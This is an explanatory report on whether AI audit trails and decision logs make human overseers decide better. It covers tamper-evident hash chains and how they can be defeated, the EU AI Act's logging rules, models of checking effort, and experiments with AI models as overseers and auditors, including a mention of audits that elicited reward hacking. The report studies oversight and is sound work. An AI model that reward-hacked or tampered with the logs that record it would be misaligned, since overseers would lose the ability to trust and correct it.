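# Do AI audit trails change what overseers do, or only record it? The evidence and how to test it

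## What an AI audit trail records and what it is expected to do

An AI audit trail is a time-ordered, tamper-evident record of what an AI system received and produced and of what people did with it. Accountants have long used the term "audit trail" for the chain of entries that leads from a figure in the books back to the original receipt. An AI audit trail is similarly meant to let someone trace an outcome, such as a refused loan or a stopped payment, back to the software and the people behind it.

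Lawmakers, standards bodies and companies want AI audit trails for two reasons. A record may let an investigator work out afterwards what happened, and people may decide more carefully when they know that a record exists. Whether a trail helps investigators depends mostly on good engineering, but the idea that it makes people more careful is a claim about human behaviour that could be false.

### A caseworker, a fraud flag and a log entry

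Consider an invented case. A caseworker in a public benefits office handles claims for housing support. An AI system compares each claim with payroll and address data and flags those that look fraudulent. One Monday morning it flags a claim with a score of 0.87 and recommends suspending payment. The caseworker opens the file, sees that the supposed second income is one payslip that appears twice, and rejects the flag. The claimant's money goes out as usual, and the office's software writes this entry:

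| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| `event_id` | 7f3a-0192 | A unique number for this event |
| `timestamp` | 5 October 2026, 10:43:41 | When the caseworker decided |
| `system` | Benefits case manager | The software that wrote the entry |
| `actor` | Caseworker 0418 | Who decided |
| `event_type` | Decision on a flag | What kind of event this is |
| `model_id` | Fraud flag, version 3.2 | Which version of the AI produced the flag |
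| `dataset_id` | Claims data, late 2025 | The data behind that version |
| `deployment_id` | Northern region | Which installation was running |
| `details`: recommendation | Suspend payment, score 0.87 | What the AI advised |
| `details`: on screen | Score; "possible second income" | What the caseworker could see |
| `details`: file opened | 10:42:07 | When the caseworker began |
| `details`: still reversible | Yes, until 17:00 | Whether stepping in could still change anything |
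| `details`: choice | Reject flag, continue payment | What the caseworker did |
| `details`: reason | "Duplicate payslip, employer changed payroll firm" | Why, in the caseworker's words |
| `prev_hash` | 9c41…e7 | A code that ties this entry to the one before |
| `curr_hash` | 5b08…2d | A code computed from this entry |

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes one compact set of fields for every event in an AI system's life. The table uses the paper's field names. The paper leaves `details` open for whatever the event needs. In the table, the `details` rows hold what makes the entry a decision record: the AI's recommendation, the person's choice, the time and any stated reason.

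The rows on what the screen showed and on whether the decision was still reversible address a complaint from practitioners. On a discussion forum hosted by the European Commission, Phiri (2026) pointed out in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* that many organisations can show that an override took place, but far fewer can show what the person had in front of them at the time. Another contributor, Royce Priem, added that such facts exist only while the decision is happening and cannot be recovered if the software does not capture them then. The point holds even though forum posts carry no official weight and Phiri promotes a recording framework of this kind.

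Even this fairly detailed entry leaves things out. The caseworker decided 94 seconds after opening the file, but the table doesn't show whether they spent that time on the payslips or whether the claim was honest.

The caseworker is the *overseer*, the person who may accept, change or reject what an AI system recommends. Rejecting the flag is an *override*, a decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research centre, similarly describes oversight as the ability to intervene or overrule an algorithm. He also complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying once a human is looking.

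One reason to doubt that human oversight is a panacea is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to treat its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of checking other available information. A caseworker might make a commission error by suspending an honest claimant's payment because the screen recommended it, or an omission error by approving a fraudulent claim because no flag appeared. Omission errors can be hard to detect from an audit trail because, without a flag, the caseworker has nothing to accept or reject. The trail may then contain the machine's score for the claim but no record of a decision.

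Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias long predates language models; researchers documented it in aviation decades ago. They argue that it is also hard to prove in a particular office, because for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been. If the trail shows a caseworker accepting 97 flags out of 100, that record is equally consistent with a careful caseworker using an excellent system and with one who clicks "accept" without checking the flags.

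### How the trail is built

Ojewale and colleagues define an audit trail as a "chronological, tamper-evident record of lifecycle events and governance decisions". Their "lifecycle" runs from the choice of training data through testing and release to daily operation and incident handling, so the caseworker's entry would be one of a great many.

Software writes most of those lines. A small program attached to each step sends an event to the log when a training run ends, a new version goes live, somebody changes a setting or a safety filter blocks an output. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging everyday requests to the AI in shortened or coded form, with a pointer to fuller logs under stricter access, because the full text would be bulky and often private.

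People write the remaining entries, which are approvals, waivers and attestations. An *approval* authorises something, as when the head of the fraud unit clears version 3.2 for the northern region. A *waiver* allows a limited departure from a normal rule. For example, a risk officer might let the launch go ahead before the bias test is complete, under a waiver that expires at the end of the year. An *attestation* is a formal statement, such as that the office holds the training data lawfully. Each of these entries names the person who decided, the reason, what the decision covers and the supporting documents. Machine events are recorded automatically and are as reliable as the code that writes them, whereas a person who writes an approval or a waiver knows that it will go on file.

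The human entries that Ojewale and colleagues describe record decisions about the system, such as whether a model may go live, rather than a caseworker's decision on a single claim. Ojewale and colleagues do ask that the trail connect AI outputs to the decisions that follow from them, so that reviewers can assess how far people relied on the AI, and they let each sector add required fields. A decision record for every claim is an addition of this kind. Without one, an office could log every approval and software update but have no record of why a caseworker rejected a particular flag.

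What makes the record tamper-evident is a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and changing a single character of the text gives a completely different code. In the software that Ojewale and colleagues built as a demonstration, the code for entry *n* is

hₙ = SHA-256(eₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function, eₙ is the content of the entry, hₙ₋₁ is the code of the entry before it, and ‖ means that the two enter the calculation together. The first entry has no predecessor and uses the fixed word "GENESIS".

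Now suppose a manager changes the caseworker's entry to read "accept flag". The code stored with the entry no longer matches its content. If the manager computes a new code, the next entry no longer matches, because it still contains the old code. A checking program reads the log from the beginning and reports the first mismatch.

The chain can expose tampering but does not prevent it. Somebody with full control of the file could change an entry and recompute every later code, or cut off the last few entries, and a bare chain would still pass the check. Ojewale and colleagues mention stronger versions, in which each writer signs their entries or an outside service holds timestamped evidence of the log. Even these do not guarantee that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. If a caseworker types "checked payslips" without opening them, the record is still valid.

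### What EU law requires, and from when

The European Union's 2024 AI Act places duties on *providers*, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on *deployers*, such as the benefits office, who use them. The duties that matter here apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either safety-related products under the laws listed in Annex I, or systems with uses listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive areas such as education and asylum.

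Article 12 deals with logging. In the European Commission's *Article 12*, the online text of the provision, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
- helping the provider to monitor the system once it is on the market
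- helping the deployer to monitor its operation

Article 12 sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which identifies people by their faces or other bodily traits. The log for such a system must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. A system that flags fraud from payroll data is not in this category, so Article 12 does not expressly require its log to record the caseworker's name, the caseworker's choice or the reason for it. *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, follows the same layout, with clauses for each of the article's purposes and, under biometric identification, a clause on the people involved in review.

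Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier note is the only psychological bias that the Act names. They add that the duty is oddly assigned, because the provider must make awareness possible but the bias arises in the deployer's office, among people the deployer chose.

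Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial site. Article 26(6), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, puts the same duty on deployers. An office that treated six months as enough could delete the caseworker's entry before a claimant appeals in the eighth month. Article 26 also requires deployers to provide competent human oversight and to monitor the system, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

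None of these four articles binds anyone yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III uses on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The regulation left the wording of the four articles unchanged, but the Commission may now limit specific logging and oversight requirements for Annex I products where other product law protects people equally well.

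A high-risk system already on the market before these duties start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. If the fraud flag counts as an Annex III use and the office had it running before December 2027, the office could have until August 2030 to comply. This staggered timetable may also be useful to researchers.

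### Two expectations

An audit trail is expected to let investigators establish later what happened. Ojewale and colleagues want organisations to be able to "reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorized it". In one of their examples, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's own underwriters then judge unsuitable. With an audit trail, the bank can establish which version was running, under which settings and with whose approval. It must still interview staff to learn why the customer got bad advice. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail gives the order of events, but that causes remain a matter of interpretation.

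The other expectation, that the caseworker decides better because the entry exists, tends to be implied rather than stated. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as an activity whose effectiveness lies in the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms". In their worked example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans, and the oversight technology they list includes software that "records diagnoses for audits". Combined with their definition, this implies that recording should help reduce harms. But Gaube and colleagues do not argue that radiologists diagnose more carefully because the software is recording. A senior radiologist in their example audits the decisions, and that person's work could account for the entire benefit.

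Other texts move more openly from what logs record to what they are expected to achieve. The unofficial summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, which the site's editors generated by machine and then revised, first says that logs allow people to trace a system's actions. Two sentences later, it gives the purpose as "to ensure accountability and safety", though neither "accountability" nor "safety" appears in the legal article itself. Compliance advice makes a similar move. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* lists the evidence of oversight as a named reviewer, that person's authority, when and how to intervene, and a record of what happens when the system misbehaves. This is sensible advice for passing an inspection, since an inspector needs something to inspect, but it is a weaker guide to whether the named reviewer was paying attention.

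Ojewale and colleagues also come close to equating records with accountability when they write that audit trails turn accountability into a "continuous, operational capability". In the sense that matters for behaviour, accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify a decision to someone who can reward or punish. They themselves say it requires identifiable people, some means of questioning them and the possibility of consequences, supported by records. A log supplies the records and perhaps the names, but the questioning and the consequences have to come from elsewhere. They leave it to future field experiments to test whether the availability of an audit changes behaviour.

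An audit trail can also improve decisions by helping people fix the software. Suppose the office's data team reads the trail and notices that caseworkers reject most flags on claimants who have just changed employer. The team corrects the model, and decisions improve. People could easily credit this improvement to the wrong expectation, because the caseworkers may be exactly as careful as before. The monitoring purposes in Article 12 concern this kind of benefit.

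An audit trail can meet one of these expectations without meeting the other. If the office logs every decision but never tells staff, an ombudsman can reconstruct the rejected flag in detail, but the log cannot have made the caseworker more careful, because the caseworker did not know about it. If the office announces that supervisors read every entry, but a software fault drops half of them without anyone noticing, caseworkers may well take more care over each flag, but the ombudsman will find gaps in the record.

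## How a record could change a decision, and what would count as an improvement

The software writes the log entry after the caseworker has decided, so the entry itself cannot affect that decision. The caseworker's expectation of what will happen to the entry later could affect it. Six conditions must all hold for that expectation to improve a decision, and a researcher could observe each of them failing.

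| What must hold | What a researcher would see if it failed |
|---|---|
| The system captures the decision | Decisions that certainly took place are missing from the log, or entries lack the person's choice |
| The overseer knows this | Staff cannot say what the system records about them |
| The overseer expects someone to read the record | Staff put the chance of a reader near zero, whatever the office's review policy promises |
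| The overseer expects a consequence | Staff expect a reader, but expect neither trouble, credit nor embarrassment to follow |
| The overseer can do better by trying | Staff with extra time and a cash prize for every error they find still find no more errors |
| The overseer does better | The first five hold, and staff still catch the same share of wrong recommendations as before |

The last two rows call for seeded errors, which are cases where the researcher already knows that the AI is wrong.

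If each of the six steps in the chain held for 80% of an office's caseworkers, independently of the others, all six would hold for only about 26% of them. A study that finds no effect of logging should therefore report which step failed. An office can tell caseworkers about a log they have never heard of, but that won't help if they can't see the payroll data that would expose a false flag.

*Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts* (Vance, Lowry and Eggett, 2015) separates the second and third steps, which are easy to confuse because both involve a feeling of being watched. Vance and colleagues designed separate screen features to make users of a university's student records system feel identifiable, monitored, likely to face evaluation, and in the presence of colleagues, and showed different combinations of them to 318 employees who used the real system. The employees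 read short stories about rule-breaking, such as a clerk who gives a woman her husband's transcript, and rated how likely they were to do the same. The features increased their sense of accountability and lowered their stated willingness to break the rules.

That result supports the middle of the chain, though it concerns only what people said they would do. It is weaker evidence about the fifth step, because recognising a false fraud flag takes skill and information as well as good intentions, while refusing to hand over a transcript takes only a decision.

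The consequence in the fourth step needn't be a punishment. In their appendix, Vance and colleagues contrast deterrence theory, which explains good conduct by the threat of sanctions, with accountability theory, which explains it by people's wish to preserve their self-image and win approval. On the second theory, having to explain oneself can improve conduct even when no penalty follows, so staff may take a log seriously in an office with no disciplinary cases.

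The fifth step depends largely on things outside the log. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI system as a search for cues that something is wrong. The cues have to be accessible and arrive in time, and the overseer has to be able to notice them and distinguish them from harmless ones. Poor motivation, attention or training can each make this harder. A log might improve motivation, and perhaps attention, but it doesn't display the payslips or train the overseer to read them.

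### When a check is worth the trouble

A small model shows how the steps combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it treats the caseworker as someone who weighs costs against benefits, which real caseworkers do only some of the time. In the model, an overseer checks a recommendation if

e × d × (B + rL) > c

where

- e is the chance that the AI is wrong
- d is the chance that a check finds the error
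- B is the overseer's own stake in getting the case right, such as conscience or professional pride
- r is the chance that someone traces an uncaught error back to the overseer
- L is what the overseer loses if that happens
- c is the cost of checking, in time and effort

B, L and c are in the same unit, such as euros, and all six values are as the overseer perceives them. If e = 0.05, d = 0.8, B = 40, L = 2,000 and c = 4, a check has a 4% chance of catching an error (0.05 × 0.8). At a cost of 4, it pays only if catching an error is worth more than 100 to the overseer.

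If nobody can trace an error (r = 0), a catch is worth 40 and the overseer doesn't check. At r = 0.01, a catch is worth 40 + 20 = 60, which is still too little to make the overseer check. At r = 0.05, it is worth 40 + 100 = 140, and the overseer checks. The overseer's decision changes at r = 0.03.

Suppose the office installs a tamper-evident log, but nobody reads it, no complaint ever leads back to it, and the caseworkers know all this. Then r stays the same, and in this model nothing changes. Harsher penalties don't help, because at r = 0 a loss of 2 million affects the decision no more than a loss of 2,000. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) reaches a similar result for AI agents that earn a bonus for verified success. The smallest bonus that makes high effort worthwhile is the cost of the effort divided by the product of the strength of verification and the gain in the chance of success.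 That bonus grows without limit as verification weakens towards zero.

How much a log could raise r depends partly on *review probability*, the overseer's estimate of the chance that someone will read a given decision record. If supervisors read 20 of the office's 2,000 entries each week and caseworkers guess this correctly, the review probability is 1%. If supervisors recognise only half of the errors in the entries they read, routine review adds 0.5 percentage points to r. Supervisors would have to read 120 entries a week to reach the 3% tipping point this way.

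A log can also raise r through complaints, even in an office with no routine review. If a claimant wrongly loses a payment and appeals, someone will look up who made the decision, which they might never find out without a log. This works mainly for errors that hurt someone who notices, because few people appeal when they receive money they weren't entitled to.

Caseworkers respond to r as they perceive it, so it may also change over time. They might overestimate it in the weeks after the office announces the log, then lower their estimate when they never hear of anyone reading an entry. A short study could cover only the first period.

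The tipping point moves a good deal when the other values change:

| Change to the example | Smallest r above which checking pays |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| A check costs 8 instead of 4 | 8% |
| The AI is wrong in 2% of cases instead of 5% | 10.5% |
| A check finds 20% of errors instead of 80% | 18% |
| The overseer's own stake is 120 instead of 40 | None needed, because the overseer checks anyway |

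On these numbers, a log does not affect the most conscientious caseworkers, who already check, or those who would not check even with a modest r. It affects only the people in between, so the same log could work in one office and fail in another. The third row also implies that keeping people checking takes more scrutiny as the AI improves, although there are also fewer errors left for them to find.

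*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) develops a much fuller model, in which workers choose whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. The gain from checking has a similar form to the one above, except that a worker who finds an error must redo the task, which makes checking less attractive. Very small differences in checking ability can lead workers to behave quite differently. A more capable AI can leave the institution worse off, because workers who are poor at checking hand over tasks they used to do well themselves.

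Huang and colleagues also examine possible remedies. Giving workers a larger share of the benefit from success affects them unevenly. Rewarding the effort of checking leads a wider range of workers to check, provided the institution can observe that effort. An audit trail might supply a rough measure of effort, such as the 94 seconds in the housing claim's entry, but an office that rewarded time spent might get longer times without any more attention.

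The value d = 0.8 may be too high. To show how real data could be used in their model, Huang and colleagues took one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases, with and without AI help, and inferred that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. Replacing 0.8 with that figure in the small model raises the tipping point from 3% to about 41%. The 9% is a rough illustration, since it comes from one person and counts a reading as correct only if it matches expert labels on all 14 conditions. Still, it suggests that the fifth step of the chain may be the one that fails on difficult tasks.

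The small model leaves out habit. A caseworker who has clicked "accept" 200 times this month may not weigh anything at the next flag. The model also treats self-image as a fixed B, whereas the accountability theory that Vance and colleagues describe implies that expecting a reader could itself make a person care more about appearing careful. Finally, the model leaves out learning. If the office sends caseworkers their own records each month, with the outcomes of appeals, they may notice that they keep missing the same kind of error. That could improve d even if no supervisor ever opened the log.

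### Sensitivity and criterion

The model also leaves out errors caused by checking, because it assumes that a check either finds an error or finds nothing. In a real office, a caseworker who is anxious about the log can examine a correct flag and persuade themselves that it is wrong.

Signal detection theory, which is used in psychology, distinguishes between *sensitivity*, how well an overseer tells wrong recommendations from right ones, and the *criterion*, how much doubt the overseer needs before rejecting one. Logging could raise a caseworker's sensitivity by making them study the evidence more closely, or it could move their criterion by making them quicker to reject anything slightly odd.

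Consider 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The numbers are again invented.

| | Before logging | After logging |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected, of 100 | 40 | 55 |
| Right recommendations rejected, of 900 | 45 | 180 |
| Total overrides | 85 | 235 |
| Correct decisions, of 1,000 | 895 | 775 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.39 | 0.97 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.95 | 0.36 |

A correct decision here means rejecting a wrong recommendation or accepting a right one, so the totals are 40 + 855 = 895 and 55 + 720 = 775.

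The last two rows use standard formulas, which appear for instance in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models choose to act. Let H be the share of wrong recommendations that overseers reject, and F the share of right ones that they reject. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

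c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The criterion is also called c by convention, but it is unrelated to the cost of checking above. A high positive criterion means that overseers need a lot of doubt before they reject. Before logging, H is 0.40 and F is 45/900 = 0.05, so d′ = −0.25 + 1.64 = 1.39 and c = 0.95. After logging, H is 0.55 and F is 0.20, so d′ = 0.13 + 0.84 = 0.97 and c = 0.36. The formulas assume that the overseer's doubts vary equally widely for right and wrong recommendations, which may not be true in a given office.

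So the overseers in the example became much readier to reject recommendations, but worse at telling which ones deserved it, and 120 more cases ended in the wrong decision. A manager who counted only overrides or caught errors might still conclude that the log had made the overseers more attentive, because overrides almost tripled and caught errors rose from 40 to 55.

If instead only the criterion had moved and sensitivity (d′) had stayed at 1.39, catching 55 errors would have meant rejecting about 93 right recommendations, and correct decisions would have fallen to about 862. If sensitivity had risen to 1.77, so that overseers caught 55 errors and still rejected only 45 right recommendations, correct decisions would have risen to 910. Overrides would have risen from 85 to about 148 in the first case but only to 100 in the second, so a count of overrides would show the harmful change far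 more clearly than the improvement.

A caseworker in this example who accepted all the AI's advice without checking it would make 900 correct decisions, more than the overseers made either before or after logging. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a model to show more generally that taking more of an AI's advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can reduce it when the person is more accurate. An office with a good AI therefore can't treat a high override rate as a sign of vigilance.

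Counting correct decisions treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they may not be. After logging, overseers caught 15 more wrong recommendations but also rejected 135 more right ones. That is a net improvement if missing a wrong recommendation is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a right one. With fraud flags, the office would protect 15 more honest households from losing their housing support but would also pay 135 more fraudulent claims. Some people would accept that. Where to set the criterion is therefore partly a question of values, and an office should settle it before looking at the results.

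Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, observed a shift of this kind in AI overseers. Five language models judged restaurant recommendations that were either correct or contained one planted error, and the reviews that exposed the error were always visible. Some recommendations came with a "trace", an account of the steps that an AI assistant claimed to have taken. The overseers rejected 39% of correct recommendations when there was no trace and 60% when there was a detailed one. They caught nearly every planted error in both conditions, and their sensitivity (d′) changed little, from 2.42 to 2.66, but their accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed trace would be worth having only if missing an error were about fifteen times as bad as rejecting a correct recommendation.

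The experiment shows how much a change in criterion can matter, but it doesn't test whether overseers behave differently when a system records them, because the trace described the assistant's work and no humans took part as overseers.

Something similar can happen with people, even without a visible drop in accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a set of words contained a given theme. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between those who saw AI recommendations and those who did not. But the groups with recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present, which shifted the kinds of mistakes they made. This study didn't vary record-keeping either, but it shows that a logging test that reports only accuracy could miss a change in the errors people make.

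Many common measures have this problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, points out that how often people agree with an AI or switch to its answer doesn't show whether they were right to do so. Over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice) are more informative measures. In the example above, over-reliance fell from 60% to 45% and under-reliance rose from 5% to 20%.

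In 20 of those experiments, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which let researchers tell who already agreed with the AI and who changed their answer to follow it. Most decision records hold only the final choice, so they couldn't be used to make this distinction.

### Changed behaviour, better decisions, better results

People who say that logging works may mean that overseers behave differently, that they decide better, or that the people affected end up better off. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

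Changed behaviour is the easiest to show because the log captures much of it, including how long caseworkers keep a file open, how often they override and how much they write. But more effort doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, against 28.9 for those who got a plain recommendation, with no significant difference in overall accuracy. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, a review of psychological research, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) treated it as an open question when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. In a later review, Hall (2015) reports that accountability has both weakened and strengthened cognitive biases. It might do harm, for example, if caseworkers expect more blame for overriding the AI than for following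 it.

To show that decisions improved, a researcher has to know which recommendations were right. In the benefits office, that could mean fully investigating a sample of claims, including claims that nobody flagged and flagged claims where caseworkers accepted the flag. Appeals alone would be a skewed sample, since they come from people who lost money. The researcher then needs to report both kinds of error, or sensitivity and criterion together.

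More correct decisions do not always lead to better results for claimants. If a caseworker correctly rejects a flag ten minutes after the payment run has closed, the family may still miss its rent. Spending three extra minutes on each of 1,000 flags takes 50 hours, more than a full week's work for one caseworker, so other claimants may wait longer. Results can also improve while the number of correct decisions falls, if the additional mistakes are minor and the avoided ones would have caused people to lose their homes.

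Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by the harm it prevents. To apply that standard, a researcher would need to know when the money arrived, whether the tenant fell into arrears and how long other claimants waited. The decision record contains none of this, because it ends with the caseworker's choice.

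## What has been tested on AI systems, and why so little

To test directly whether AI audit trails change decisions, a researcher would compare overseers who differ only in what happens to their decision records. The benefits office could log the decisions of only half its caseworkers. Or it could log everyone but tell only half of them, or tell everyone but have supervisors read the records of only half. The researcher would also have to measure what the caseworkers decided, and ideally know which flags were wrong.

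People who recommend record-keeping have mostly not tested whether it changes what overseers do. Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small software library that lets developers add an audit trail to common AI tools with few changes to their code, but they left the audit trail's effect on behaviour to future field experiments. Gaube and colleagues developed a template for planning human oversight that prompts organisations to record the rationale for decisions. To test how well it supports planning, they applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped to expose gaps, such as two overseers in the hiring case who might each leave a problem to the other, but they did not measure whether overseers who record their rationale make fewer mistakes.

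### What a search turned up

A search of arXiv, a large open archive of research preprints, looked for direct evidence on 4 December 2026. Its five queries covered:

- logging or audit trails and overrides
- accountability manipulations and automation bias
- field experiments on the availability of audits
- process versus outcome accountability and AI advice
- being observed while using AI

The search returned 29 distinct papers. None compared overseers who had an AI audit trail with overseers who did not. The closest was an experiment that randomised whether someone else could see how much workers relied on an AI.

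The search did not cover PubMed, the main index of medical research, or trial registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers announce studies before they have results. Much of the research on accountability also appears in psychology and management journals, and many of those papers are never posted to arXiv. Five queries aimed directly at the question found very little, but because of these gaps, the search does not prove that the field is empty.

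### Workers whose reliance on AI was visible

The closest experiment is *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), in which workers did a task with AI recommendations. For a randomly chosen group, a personnel specialist could see how much each worker relied on the AI. Workers in the control group knew the specialist would not see this, and they relied on the AI 30.5% of the time. Letting the specialist see it reduced reliance by about 4 percentage points (14%), to roughly 26%.

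This is evidence that a record can do more than help people reconstruct events later. Measuring reliance requires recording workers' answers in both groups, so the difference between the groups was who would see the record. In terms of the six-step chain, workers behaved differently when the experiment changed whether they expected a reader, and probably whether they expected a consequence.

Relying less on an AI helps only when its advice is wrong, so lower reliance doesn't show that the workers decided better. The paper's theoretical model predicts that visibility lowers accuracy when workers expect a penalty for relying on the AI, although the paper adds that other influences could sustain or even improve accuracy. The specialist saw only each worker's overall rate of reliance across all rounds. A worker can lower this rate by rejecting more advice, whether right or wrong, which would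 shift their criterion without improving their sensitivity.

A full decision record would show which recommendations the worker rejected and perhaps why, so it might encourage better judgement. But if caseworkers think their manager dislikes overrides, a visible record could lead them to accept more flags. The experiment therefore supports the claim that visibility matters, but it doesn't show which effect a given office's log would have.

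### Overseers who read a trace

Chen and colleagues ran an experiment in which AI overseers judged restaurant recommendations. It tested how reading a record affects overseers, not how being recorded affects them. The experiment is easy to mistake for a test of audit trails because Chen and colleagues write that traces "double as the audit trail attached to an AI system's output".

Each of the 19 tasks asked for a restaurant that met several criteria, for example a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. A wrong recommendation failed exactly one of them. The overseers saw each recommendation with one of four traces:

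- no trace
- a four-step summary of what the assistant claimed to have done
- a walk through every criterion
- the same walk with an added claim to have double-checked one particular criterion, which was the violated one whenever the recommendation was wrong

In half of the cases, each customer review had a label naming the restaurant it was about. Five models and three runs of every combination produced 4,551 usable judgments.

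Taken together, the overseers caught over 99% of the wrong recommendations with every trace, even the one with the false claim of double-checking. The rise in rejections of correct recommendations differed greatly between models:

| Overseer | Reviews without labels: no trace → longest trace | Reviews with labels: no trace → longest trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
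| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | Roughly flat |

The two Claude models, the only frontier models in the experiment, rejected slightly more correct work as the trace grew longer, but those rises could be due to chance. Without labels, about 60% of the reasons overseers gave for rejecting correct work were that they could not tell which restaurant a review described. With labels, no overseer gave that reason, but the other three models still rejected more correct work as the trace grew longer. The worst of them, Qwen3-Next-80B, reported nearly the same average confidence when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9).

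In every condition, the overseers recorded a verdict, a confidence rating, a reason and the evidence they used. To test the effect of being recorded, Chen and colleagues would have had to keep the trace fixed and vary whether the overseer expected anyone to read its reasons.

The result is still relevant to offices where a second reviewer reads what the first one wrote. A long account of careful checking might make the second reviewer more suspicious of sound decisions, at least if that reviewer is an AI model like the three that reacted. We can learn little from the result about errors that the evidence on the screen doesn't expose.

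*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) has a similar limitation. It shows that the records an auditor receives can change an audit a great deal, but it did not vary whether the auditors themselves were on record. AI auditors probed other models for bad behaviour, and a judge scored the behaviour they elicited. When the auditors also received transcripts of the target model, the odds of a higher score for reward hacking (gaming a measure of success instead of doing the task) rose almost 25-fold. When they received the codebase instead, the odds fell to about a quarter. The material made no consistent difference for two other kinds of bad behaviour.

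### People and models who know who is watching

Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, came closer to studying the experience of being watched. They recruited 20 computer science students, in ten pairs who already knew each other. Each student worked on programming problems for 17 minutes in each of three settings: alone with an AI assistant, with their partner and a shared assistant whose exchanges both could see, and with their partner but with a private assistant each.

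| | Alone with AI | Partner, private assistants | Partner, shared assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility to understand AI suggestions before using them (scale of 1 to 7) | 2.80 | 2.60 | 6.05 |
| Share of the submitted code that the AI wrote | 23.1% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Share of AI suggestions that students used, discussed or followed up | 83.1% | 45.0% | 67.2% |
| Sub-tasks completed, of 3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

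Students felt more responsible when a partner could see their prompts. One said that being watched would make them try to understand the code first instead of copying it. But the share of AI-written code was almost identical whether the assistant was shared or private. Having a partner at all seems to have changed what students did, while visible prompts mainly changed how they felt. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that measure only felt accountability or, like the one by Vance and colleagues, stated intentions.

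The study is also small, and its estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 23.1% figure runs from 4.4% to 66.5%. In one pair, 56% of the final code came from the AI despite the partner, and one of the two students attributed this to habit. Over the 90-minute sessions, students in general felt less responsible and used more AI-written code. Daryanto and colleagues did not measure whether students accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones, so the study does not show whether the partner improved their judgement.

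The study also does not test the effect of recording, because the researchers filmed every session and stored all the code and exchanges with the AI, even for students who worked alone. Only the live audience varied. A friend watching in real time is probably a much stronger influence than a log that a stranger might read later.

The effect of a record may also depend on who reads it. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) told some online workers that an AI would judge their output and others that humans would. Those with an AI judge produced more, but their work was worse for a given quantity, and they were more likely to use outside tools such as language models. Both groups expected to be judged, so the study doesn't test the effect of having a record. It does suggest that staff may respond differently to software reading their log entries than to a supervisor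 reading them.

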